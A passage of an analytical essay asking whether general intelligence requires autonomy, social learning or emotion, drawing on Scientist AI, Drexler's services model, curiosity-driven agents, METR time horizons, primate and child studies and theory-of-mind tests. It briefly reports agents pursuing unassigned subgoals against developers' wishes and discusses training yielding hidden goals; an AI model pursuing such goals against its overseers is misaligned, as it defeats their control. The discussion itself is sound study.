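| Property | Why general intelligence would need it | Effects of a deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | A mind is the control system of an autonomous agent | Loss of interest, poor attention, involuntary movements |
| Cognitive | Complex problems require thought beyond the immediate present | Impulsiveness, short-sightedness, lack of imagination |
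| Intentional | Otherwise people have to give the system's outputs their meaning | Delusion, disorientation, failure to recognise objects |

The argument for cognition is the most convincing, because a machine that could only react to what was in front of it would never finish a drug study. The medical argument for autonomy is weaker. Tourette's syndrome causes involuntary movements, but it doesn't make anyone less generally intelligent. Some patients with damage deep in the brain start almost nothing by themselves, yet answer questions and solve problems normally when prompted. These patients suggest that a mind can keep its intelligence after losing most of its initiative. They don't show that a mind could develop without initiative, because they learned what they know before the damage.

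Kugele and Franklin's examples show that their argument requires an agent to act on some set of preferences of its "own", but not to have chosen its final goals. They count ordinary reinforcement learning agents as autonomous, although an engineer usually writes the reward that such an agent learns to collect. The agent in Legg and Hutter's measure, whose reward comes from the environment, would also qualify, as would the desk machine during the drug study, since it prefers actions that bring it closer to an answer.

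### Goals that come from staying alive

Enactive theories in cognitive science set a higher standard for what makes a goal an agent's own. According to these theories, minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. A bacterium must take in food and repair its membrane, or it will fall apart. Sugar is therefore good for it and strong acid is bad for it, without anyone having assigned it a goal. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has no such stake in the temperature, because nothing happens to it if the room gets cold. By this argument, a computer's goals belong to its makers or users, because the computer continues to exist whether or not it achieves them.

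In *Narrow and general intelligence*, Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026) report that many of them think human intelligence is so general because people have to maintain homeostasis, the stable internal conditions that life requires, in changing and often hostile circumstances. A living thing can't know in advance what will threaten it, so it has to be able to cope with almost anything. They also say that people who aim for AGI typically want it to choose its own goals. They therefore question whether a network that learned to forage for food and balance a pole was a step towards AGI, because its designers had assigned both tasks.

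Self-maintenance is clearly not enough for general intelligence, because bacteria manage it. To see whether it is necessary, suppose engineers made the desk machine pay for its own electricity by selling its research, and let it shut down for good if the money ran out. It would have something at stake and might choose more profitable projects, but its ability to work out whether a drug slows a disease would not change. The enactive argument may be right about where a system's own goals come from, but it does not by itself show that intelligence depends on having them.

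The argument about breadth is more plausible as a claim about development, since the pressure to survive could be a good way to produce a flexible mind. One of the papers that Markose and colleagues review describes a simulated agent that had to satisfy needs for heat and water. Its control system balanced these needs in three scenarios, including when the surroundings made this difficult. This is far from general intelligence, and a strict enactivist would deny that the agent had goals of its own, because a simulated agent can't die of thirst.

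### Answering questions without wanting anything

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building Scientist AI, a system that would understand the world as well as a scientist does but have no final goals. They propose it mainly because they think powerful AI agents would be dangerous. If general intelligence needs final goals, such a system should be impossible to build.

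*Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper that proposes Scientist AI, divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another). A program that learns to tell cats from dogs by matching the probabilities in its data has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers arbitrarily gave cats double weight. A language model trained only to predict human text isn't goal-directed, though further training to follow instructions typically makes it so. Scientist AI would have intelligence, very limited affordances and no goals. A web page about the proposal says the system would be non-agentic but no less general.

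One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data. Another would use them to work out how probable an answer *Y* is, given a question *X*. In symbols, with *T* for a theory and *D* for the data:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T), summed over every theory T

The system gives more weight to a theory that fits the data well and takes few bits to state. Suppose there are only two theories of a disease, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If a drug has an 80% chance of working under the more probable theory and a 30% chance under the other, the system calculates the overall chance as 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%, reports that number and stops. It has no reason to prefer that the drug works, and it keeps no memory from one question to the next.

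Science also requires experiments, and Scientist AI would suggest those likely to reduce uncertainty the most. If two theories are equally probable, and a blood test would be positive 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other, one result removes about half of the uncertainty on average (0.53 of one bit). A test equally likely to be positive under both theories removes none. People would carry out the experiment and add the result to the data, and the process would repeat.

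In this design, the machine proposes subgoals, such as learning the result of the blood test, while people decide which disease to study and whether to run the test. This is a good argument that expert understanding doesn't require final goals, but not yet a demonstration. Bengio and colleagues say researchers have tried the relevant methods only on theories in particular domains, with neural networks much smaller than the leading models.

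A sceptic might reply that any system this capable would develop goals anyway. Bengio answers in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors. This is only partly reassuring, because training doesn't pick a predictor at random. If pursuing a hidden goal helped a system score well, training could produce one of these rare predictors.

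Scientist AI also couldn't fully replace a human scientist. Bengio and colleagues accept that many human tasks require agency. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio says that agentic abilities may be the biggest remaining gap between AI and human-level intelligence, apart from control of a body. A definition of AGI that requires a system to do whole jobs would therefore exclude Scientist AI, but one that requires only expert answers might include it.

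However, the gap would be easy to close. A user could ask the system what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer with ordinary software, feed back the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a danger, but it also supports their argument that intelligence and goals are separable, because the user would supply the combined system's goal and could change it without changing the part that models the world.

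### General intelligence as a set of services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes a different case for general intelligence without an agent that has broad goals. He imagines a large collection of AI services, including the service of developing new services when people ask for them. The collection could do practically anything, although no single system in it would have to. It might include agents, but as products built for particular tasks.

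His main example is translation. A translator benefits from knowing about history, psychology and chemistry, so a superhuman translation system might contain more knowledge about the world than any person has. But its task is limited to turning a text into a translation. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will use its knowledge only for translating, and trying to stay switched on or acquire money would not help it translate.

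Drexler also uses Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. People usually cite it to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals, but Drexler points out that it also allows for small goals, such as finishing a translation.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted large language models quite well, though he had not foreseen the technology. He has a point, because one model can translate a letter, debug a program and plan a holiday for different users without an overall aim that connects these jobs. His case is less clear for long projects, where somebody has to decide which services to use, in what order and when to abandon a plan. He expects people to keep making the biggest strategic decisions, because speed matters less there and people can evaluate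 an AI's advice. But most decisions within a project are smaller, and there are far too many for a person to approve each one.

### Whether hard research needs an agent

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems limited to giving information will lose out to systems that act, partly because systems that act are faster. If human checks take up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of that process. Waiting a day for a doctor's approval adds little to a six-month drug trial, but the same delay would make up nearly all the time needed for a software experiment that runs for a minute.

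The essay's other reason is that agency can improve intelligence itself. A system learns more from the same effort if it can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run next and how long to think about each problem. A medical trial that adapts to early results, for example, can often reach a conclusion with a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. An agent that has learned when to stop acting should also do at least as well as a system that can never act, because it can stop whenever action doesn't help.

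*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* applies this argument to Bengio's proposal, claiming that if actively seeking information is the best way to do science, Scientist AI will always trail systems that are free to explore. This is a fair point about speed, but Scientist AI would also choose experiments. In any case, both pieces describe choices of subgoals. For example, a trial that moves patients to the more informative group is still answering a question the researchers chose.

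Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, takes the argument further in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. A biologist can't plan years of experiments in full, because the number of possible results grows too quickly. To succeed, she has to return to her target whenever something goes wrong. Soares calls this behaviour "wanting", whether or not the system feels anything, and he would be extremely surprised if a machine became good at long projects without it.

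In the comments, Paul Christiano, also a safety researcher, answers that software could query a model at each step for the action that would best serve the project. The whole system would keep returning to its target, but the model could be used just as well for a different target the next day. Another commenter mentions chess programs, which plan many moves ahead but do nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board.

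Soares seems right that long projects require persistence, as does Christiano that this persistence can serve a goal supplied from outside. Soares also says that a system might pursue a different goal from the one its developers intended. That is a serious worry about what training might produce, but it doesn't mean that a system must have a final goal of its own to finish the work.

*The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* raises a harder case, the choice of which problems deserve money and attention. The choice depends on people's values, and the essay concludes that nobody can delegate it to a machine, partly because a machine can't be accountable for it. Many such choices still serve a further goal. Someone who wants to reduce deaths from cancer can ask the desk machine which line of research is most likely to do so. In pure mathematics, though, a theorem may matter only to people who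 find it interesting. The desk machine could learn to predict which theorems mathematicians would value, as a good editor does, without valuing any of them itself. Whether people should let it act on those predictions is a question about responsibility and doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is.

### Curiosity as a source of tasks

A machine might also find its own tasks because its designers make it curious. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), using video games. Their agent received a reward whenever it failed to predict the result of its own action:

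reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂ − φ‖²

Here φ is a list of numbers that describes the next screen, φ̂ is the agent's prediction of that list, and η sets the size of the reward. If the agent predicts (2, 1) and the true description is (2, 4), the squared error is 9, and with η = 1 the reward is half of that, or 4.5. Once the agent can predict the result correctly, the reward falls to zero and the agent has to look for something new.

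Some surprises aren't worth pursuing, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, which nobody can predict. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained another network to work out from two successive screens which action the agent had taken between them. Details unrelated to the agent's actions didn't help with this, so the descriptions tended to leave them out.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent got through more than 30% of the first level without any reward from the game. It also learned to kill or dodge enemies, because dying early would have kept it from seeing new parts of the level. The agent had in effect found its own task of getting past the enemies, but its final goal was a formula that the researchers had written.

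Burda, Edwards and colleagues extended the method to 54 environments in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) and found a serious weakness. When they put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, the agent explored much more slowly. The random pictures never became predictable, so they remained rewarding. An AI scientist with the same flaw might spend its budget measuring pure noise. Rewarding information gain, as Bengio and colleagues propose, avoids this problem in principle because a random picture doesn't help to decide between theories.

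More recent systems use a language model's general knowledge to decide what to try next. In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues connected GPT-4 to the building game *Minecraft*. Given its character's possessions and location, the model proposed a suitable next task, wrote code to do it and saved the code that worked. It chose hundreds of small steps, but the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible came from its instructions. Drexler had argued that this kind of open-ended learning can build skills for limited tasks. For example, an agent that explored chemistry out of curiosity could later apply what it learned to a single question about a drug.

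People didn't choose their curiosity either, since evolution supplied it, but the difference may be that they can revise what they care about. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* treats this ability as the mark of strong autonomy, which requires a "self modification function" that can rebuild the system's standards for judging its actions. Mario's curiosity formula had no such function. But the ability to revise one's deepest values seems a strange condition for general intelligence, since a woman who has never reconsidered whether her children's welfare matters is no less intelligent for it.

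### What systems had shown by autumn 2026

The best-known measure of unsupervised work is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives estimates of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure may be slightly high, because a later correction lowered some recent values by up to 20%. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks.

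An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours, so no one can leave it alone for that long and trust the result. If a project consisted of ten such tasks in a row, and the agent could neither notice nor repair its failures, it would complete the project about once in a thousand attempts. Sixteen hours is also only two working days, while METR's definition of AGI includes projects that last for months. The time horizons show rapid progress in unsupervised execution, but the agents remain below the desk machine's level.

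The AI companies' figures on their own research are more informative about subgoals. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading research presumably involves many decisions about what to try next. But people supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led, so the figure needs outside confirmation. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also describes agents that propose hypotheses and design experiments, and identifies checking their ideas as the new bottleneck. Agents have also pursued subgoals that nobody assigned, sometimes against their developers' wishes.

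OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". The system does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security (September 2026) reported that over half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". This describes how the company divides the work, but does not show whether its models could set good priorities if allowed to. People could also choose a project's purpose and let an AI lead the project, as the upper levels of the DeepMind autonomy scale allow.

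| Grade of autonomy | Arguments that need it | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised execution | Kugele and Franklin; Soares on long projects | Good for tasks of several hours, with frequent failures; not shown for months |
| Choosing subgoals | *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*; Soares; the household examples behind the Tong test | Substantial, but mostly from the companies themselves and under supervision |
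| Choosing final goals | The enactive argument; definitions that require such goals, such as that of Roli and colleagues | No clear case |

The bottom of the table is empty, but that is only weak evidence that machines can't choose final goals, because companies have little reason to let them. If systems kept getting better at long, varied research while people still chose its purpose, that would count against the claim that general intelligence needs goals of its own. So far, the visible weakness of these systems is that they are unreliable over long projects, and giving them a stake in their own survival or a freely chosen purpose would not obviously fix that.

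## Whether general intelligence needs social interaction

Every human expert learned to speak from other people, and later had teachers, colleagues and rivals. The desk machine has had none of these. People need others to become intelligent in the ordinary human way, but this may not be true of every kind of intelligence. The dispute is mostly about whether anyone could build or train a general intelligence that had never learned among others.

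### How people build on each other's work

Many animals learn from each other. Birds and whales pass on songs, and some fish learn routes from other fish. But *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* finds little evidence that apes teach explicitly. Adult apes mostly just let youngsters watch from close by. People teach on purpose, using language, so each generation can begin roughly where the last one stopped. An engineer who improves a jet engine doesn't first have to discover metalworking. Researchers call this build-up "cumulative culture".

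The contrast between humans and apes may partly reflect different standards of evidence. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recounts the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that researchers wanted proof that ape traditions spread by imitation or teaching, but assumed that human traditions did. Still, no ape tradition has led to technology as complex as a jet engine.

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues argue that a similar process could let machines keep producing new ideas. Four of the five work at Google DeepMind. They say a fixed set of data limits what an algorithm can discover. One trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. A machine that acts can create its own data, but in a small, unchanging world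 it soon settles into a routine and sees nothing new. Other agents can prevent this because they keep changing its world.

In games, for example, a beginner that only played a grandmaster would lose every time, so it couldn't learn from the results which of its moves were better. If it plays copies of itself, its opponent improves as it does, so the two are always evenly matched. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compare this to cheetahs and their prey, which each evolved to run faster because the other did.

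Each of these social processes tends to stop producing anything new when it operates alone. In two-player contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled players end up with a small set of strategies, each of which beats the next in a cycle. If inventing takes a lot of effort, copiers can do better than inventors until there is little new to copy. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think human culture has kept producing new things because it combines competition, cooperation, social learning and language, so that each invention creates opportunities for further inventions. They call this "compounding innovation", and they think a machine system that combined the same processes would be more likely to achieve it.

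This argument supports social interaction as a promising route to general intelligence, but it doesn't rule out other routes. The double-slit example also supports the argument less than it seems to. A physicist who had read every book in the libraries of 1800 couldn't have predicted the result either, because she needed an experiment rather than other people. A machine working alone in a laboratory could get new data from nature.

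Living in groups doesn't always make individuals cleverer. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that when a group becomes so tightly organised that it acts as a unit, its members tend to become simpler. Some social insects, for example, have specialised castes with smaller brains.

### Children and apes

If people are clever mainly because they learn from each other, young children should be unusually good at dealing with others before they are unusually good at anything else. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction against the idea that humans have more general intelligence, which should give children an equal lead on every kind of task.

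They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Children of that age can talk but haven't started school. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks included copying a solution, following somebody's gaze and working out what a person was trying and failing to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

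| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The overall pattern fits the prediction, but a large part of the social gap comes from the social-learning score, which is based on only three trials per participant. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees would shrink from 38 points to about 20.

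The tie on causality is also misleading, because children did better on three of the four causal tasks, such as using a noise to find a reward. The scores evened out because of the fourth, a single trial in which 74% of the chimpanzees but only 23% of the children used a stick to get an out-of-reach reward. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans could be specialised in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example. That would make the difference less social than their main interpretation suggests.

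Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list this study among several that tested apes in cages and compared them with children of a different age and upbringing. Its apes were 3 to 21 years old. The cages can't fully explain why the apes did worse on the social tasks, because the chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks under the same conditions. Upbringing is a more serious problem, because the children had spent their lives among people who point at things and look at them, which would help mainly with the social tasks. In an earlier experiment on pointing, two apes raised by people in a human cultural setting did about as well as the children.

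This criticism weakens the claim that evolution gave humans special social skills. But it supports the broader idea that a mind becomes more capable by growing up among others, since the two apes apparently learned something most apes never get the chance to learn.

Later studies raise doubts about the tests. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If such different animals get similar scores, the tasks may be too coarse to measure general intelligence, and the tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks would then mean little.

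Orangutans provide better evidence that social life can improve thinking about other things. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, under similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. Forss and colleagues suggest that where animals have more chances to learn from each other, evolution favours better learning of every kind, including learning alone. Two species are a small sample, and they may differ for other reasons. The advantage also seems to be innate, a result of the species' history rather than the company each animal had, and an engineer would not have to repeat that history to build a good learner.

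Social skill is not enough for general intelligence. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, probably because people have bred dogs to live in human homes.

### The Bucharest trial

Comparisons between species can't show how growing up with less attention from others affects an individual. Researchers can't ethically deprive children of attention, but Romania already had many abandoned children in institutions. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project moved some of these children to foster families and followed both them and the children it had not moved into adulthood. *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007) describes many such institutions as having too few carers, rigid routines and little to see, do or talk about.

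The researchers screened 187 children, excluded 51 for medical reasons and drew numbers from a hat to divide the other 136 into two equal groups. One group stayed in institutional care, while the other moved, at an average age of 21 months, to foster families the project had recruited. The random draw mattered because families who choose a child may pick the healthier ones, which would make family life look more beneficial than it is. For comparison, the researchers also followed children from the same city who lived with their own parents.

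| Age at test | Assigned to institutional care | Assigned to foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 77.1 | 85.7 | 103.4 |
| 54 months | 73.3 | 81.0 | 109.3 |
| 18 years | 64.7 | 73.5 | 94.8 |

These are average scores on developmental or IQ tests. The tests changed as the children grew, so the differences between groups are more meaningful than the changes over time.

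At 18, the foster care group was still ahead by an estimated 9 IQ points, according to *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022). Only 95 people remained in this comparison, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 1 point to 17. The trial may also understate the benefit of family life, because the researchers did not stop children in the other group from leaving. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that many of them were living in some kind of family by about age 12.

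Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of early care accounted statistically for 49% of the effect on IQ. In a separate analysis, the security of the child's attachment to a carer accounted for 71%. Height, weight and head size did not account for the effect, but the researchers could not rule out better food, schools or neighbourhoods. The much larger gap between both groups and the children who had never lived in an institution is harder to interpret, because it did not result from random assignment. For example, the institutionalised children had weighed about 570 grams less at birth.

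The trial gives good evidence that growing up in a family can raise a human child's intelligence. Whether this applies to machines depends on what the families provided. A foster mother who talks to a child while they cook gives him affection, but also words, explanations and corrections. The institutions provided little of either, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the relationship and how much from the information. An engineer could give a machine the information without the relationship. Even if the relationship itself matters, perhaps because it makes an infant feel safe enough to explore, a machine that doesn't get frightened might not need it.

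### Inheriting a culture and adding to it

A language model learns from textbooks, arguments, letters and computer code that people wrote over many generations, so it gets many of the products of teaching and cooperation without having taken part in either. This is the best reply to the argument from human development. A toddler needs somebody to show her things because she can't read, and even an adult can get through only a tiny part of a library, but a model can learn from text from the start and get through far more of it than a person can.

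The model does get a kind of correction from people, because developers usually train it further on human judgments of its answers. But this is very different from growing up among people, and the judges don't have to form any relationship with the model.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues reply that "assimilation does not imply creation". The library of human writing exists because people kept adding to it, and a system that only absorbed it could not go beyond it. A model cannot simply write its own library either, because a model trained on its own unfiltered output tends to lose the unusual cases. Suppose one sentence in a thousand describes a rare disease, and the model produces such sentences slightly less often than they appeared in its training data. A second model trained on that output has even fewer examples to learn from, and after enough rounds the disease is no longer mentioned.

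A model can learn from its own output if the output is filtered. For example, it can write a hundred programs, run them, and train on those that work. Some of these may be programs nobody had written before, and a computer can check them without a community's help. Systems that learned Go by playing against themselves also found strong moves that human players had not considered, though playing against a copy of oneself is social interaction only in a very weak sense. Filtering is harder where no quick check exists, as in history or much of medicine. In these fields, people rely on critics with different knowledge and interests, and a machine might benefit from such critics too.

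Most people also add very little to human knowledge. A good nurse or bus driver may never invent anything that others copy, but nobody thinks they lack general intelligence. Whether a machine can add to a culture as well as inherit it therefore matters more to what a society of machines could achieve than to whether one machine is an AGI.

Some researchers want to build a sociable creature first and let expertise come later. *Interactive embodied evolution for socially adept Artificial General Creatures* (Godin-Dubois, Weissl and colleagues, 2024) proposes something like an artificial pet. Software would breed simulated creatures, a person would choose the promising ones, and some would become 3D-printed robots that learned from living with people. The researchers expect expert skills to emerge in the long run, as happened in evolution, whereas language models have so far developed expert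 skills first. This is a proposal without results, but it would have one advantage even if expert skills never emerged, because people could learn over time whether to trust such a creature.

### Social skill without a social life

If social skill could come only from living among others, language models should be bad at dealing with people. Psychologists often test one part of this skill, theory of mind, with stories about false beliefs. In one such story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, a child has to distinguish Sally's belief from where the marble really is.

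For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski wrote 40 new false-belief tasks. Each included versions in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to answer all 16 questions in a task correctly to pass it. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

A small change to a test could still make a language model fail. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman used a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Someone who sees only the label will think the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person in the story would expect chocolate, although she could see the popcorn. It seems to have followed the usual pattern of such stories instead of working out what she could see.

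*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did badly at recognising when somebody had accidentally said something tactless. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker probably didn't know, and failed because it avoided committing to that conclusion.

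All these models are old, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what current systems can do. But they show why Hendrycks and colleagues want evaluators to vary familiar questions.

Live conversation is harder to prepare for than a written story. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decide which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of human character, judges chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Without those instructions, they chose it 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

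The result shows that a model can imitate casual conversation very well for five minutes, but not that it could keep a friend, notice over several weeks that a colleague was unhappy, or repair a quarrel. The effect of the instructions also suggests that the judges responded largely to style.

Persuasion is a better test in one respect, because the other person has to do something. Hackenburg and colleagues report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The study shows that a system can outdo skilled people at an important social task without having grown up among them. It doesn't establish that the systems have better theory of mind than the experts, because persuading somebody may depend as much on a ready supply of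 facts as on understanding the listener.

One could still deny that this is real social cognition. Markose and colleagues describe a paper by Caucke and others which argues that human social cognition depends on some individual autonomy, so robots under outside control do not engage in it. This requirement comes from how social cognition is defined, so no number of donations could refute it. For most purposes, including concerns about manipulation, the results matter more than the definition.

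Together, these studies are strong evidence against the claim that social skill requires human-like social learning, although the models learned from text that people wrote. They don't show whether machines could build new knowledge together, as people do.

### Learning among AI agents

In 2024, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues judged that systems with many agents still failed to build new innovations on earlier ones. Simple forms of social learning already worked. For example, agents trained by reward would follow a more knowledgeable agent through a maze, although they learned only what that guide already knew. Some could do this in new surroundings with unfamiliar guides.

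Language models can also develop shared habits. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name for something. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, but the whole population settled on one name. People settle many customs in a similar way. However, a shared name is only a convention, so the agents didn't have to discover anything about the world.

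Vallinder and Hughes came closer to cumulative culture in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents took turns deciding how much to give to another agent, which received twice the amount, so all the agents did better if all were generous. The most successful half survived each generation, and new agents could see the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. The Claude groups accumulated something useful, but the game was very simple, and the models' training data probably included a great deal about cooperation.

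Too much communication may make agents less inventive. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite work by Nisioti and others suggesting that agents are best at discovering inventions that build on earlier ones when the groups that share experiences keep changing. If every agent sees everything at once, they may all adopt the first decent idea and stop looking for better ones. Copies of one model could be especially prone to this because they start with the same knowledge and blind spots.

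A fair test of whether general intelligence needs social interaction would compare a group of AI agents with a single agent that had the same total computing power. Both would work on a long series of problems in which later solutions depended on earlier ones. In the group, new agents would regularly replace old ones and inherit only their notes. If the group's lead kept growing, that would be good evidence that interaction contributes something that extra computing time does not. If the single agent kept up by criticising its own work and keeping good records, interaction would look more like one useful method among several than a requirement.

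## Whether general intelligence needs emotion

Some researchers argue that a generally intelligent machine would need emotions, because without them it would have no good way to decide what matters. The claim is hard to judge until they say what they mean by emotion in a machine.

Recognising an emotion, expressing it, having a state that works like it and feeling it are all different. If a researcher writes to the desk machine that her drug trial has collapsed, the machine might recognise her despair, reply that it is sorry, enter a state like alarm that makes it drop its other jobs, or find that alarm unpleasant. A system can do some of these without the others. For example, a recorded station announcement expresses regret for a late train without recognising anybody's annoyance.

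The phrase "emotional intelligence" can also cause confusion. In *Future Trends for Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Cichocki and Kuleshov use it for an AI that assesses and regulates its own performance, for example when its data are noisy. They call systems that detect human emotions "Emotional AI". A weather program that reported its own uncertainty would partly meet their definition of emotional intelligence, but few people would call it emotional.

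### Interrupting one task for another

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs didn't think as people do. He wrote that human thought is closely tied to emotion and almost always serves several motives at once. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon tried to show how a system that does only a few things at a time could have both features.

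Simon thinks a system can have several goals without emotion. It can put them in a queue and work on each until it succeeds, finds a good enough result, runs out of time or has tried everything it knows. It can also combine several aims in one goal, such as eating a legally bought, properly cooked dinner with a knife and fork. A queue works if the goals take up a small part of the available time and arise well before they become urgent. For example, someone who gets hungry long before starving can finish a letter before eating.

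Someone who finishes a sum before looking up at a falling branch may be killed. Simon concludes that part of the system must keep watching for urgent events while the rest works, and must be able to interrupt the current task. The urgent event may be a danger, a bodily need or an alarming memory. He describes a simple rule for bodily needs, in which the drive grows with the hours of deprivation and interrupts other activity once it passes a threshold.

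This also explains why emotion fades with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to focus on the road, while a skilled one rarely has to. Simon suggests that other people provoke so much emotion because they are the most active part of our surroundings and often hard to predict.

The desk machine would need interrupts as well. If a hospital reported that patients on the drug were collapsing when the machine was halfway through a three-day analysis, it would have to deal with the report immediately. It might run a separate copy of itself for each goal, but the copies would still compete for one laboratory and one budget. Simon argues that parallel parts need a coordinator if they depend on each other, and that the coordinator has to handle tasks one at a time. His argument therefore seems right for any agent with several goals, limited resources and surroundings that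 can change before it finishes a task.

It is less clear that the argument is about emotion. Simon calls the interruption mechanism "emotion", but he also notes that EPAM, an early program that simulated rote learning, already interrupted its memorising when a new syllable appeared. A printer that stops a job when it runs out of paper does something similar. If every such priority system counts as emotion, engineers built emotion into machines decades ago. Otherwise, Simon has shown that general intelligence needs interruption, but not that it needs emotion.

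Besides switching a person from one task to another, fear can keep them alert for minutes after a noise and change which risks seem worth taking. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) belong to a tradition that treats emotions as disturbances that accompany interruptions and conflicts between goals, so an interruption could happen without an emotion. The urges and "social affections" in BIGAI's (C, U, V) framework also do more than interrupt an agent's tasks, because they help create them. Anyone arguing that general intelligence needs states like these would have to show that they do something a good scheduler can't.

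### The Iowa gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio claims that people need emotions to make good decisions. His "somatic marker hypothesis" began with patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were impaired and they made bad decisions in their own lives. Damasio proposed that experience attaches bodily reactions, such as a sinking stomach, to the options a person considers, and that these reactions steer the person away from some options and toward others.

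Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues tested the idea with a card game. The player gets $2,000 in play money and chooses cards from four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* reports how often the losses occur.

| Deck | Win per card | Cards in ten with a loss | Total loss per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
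|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
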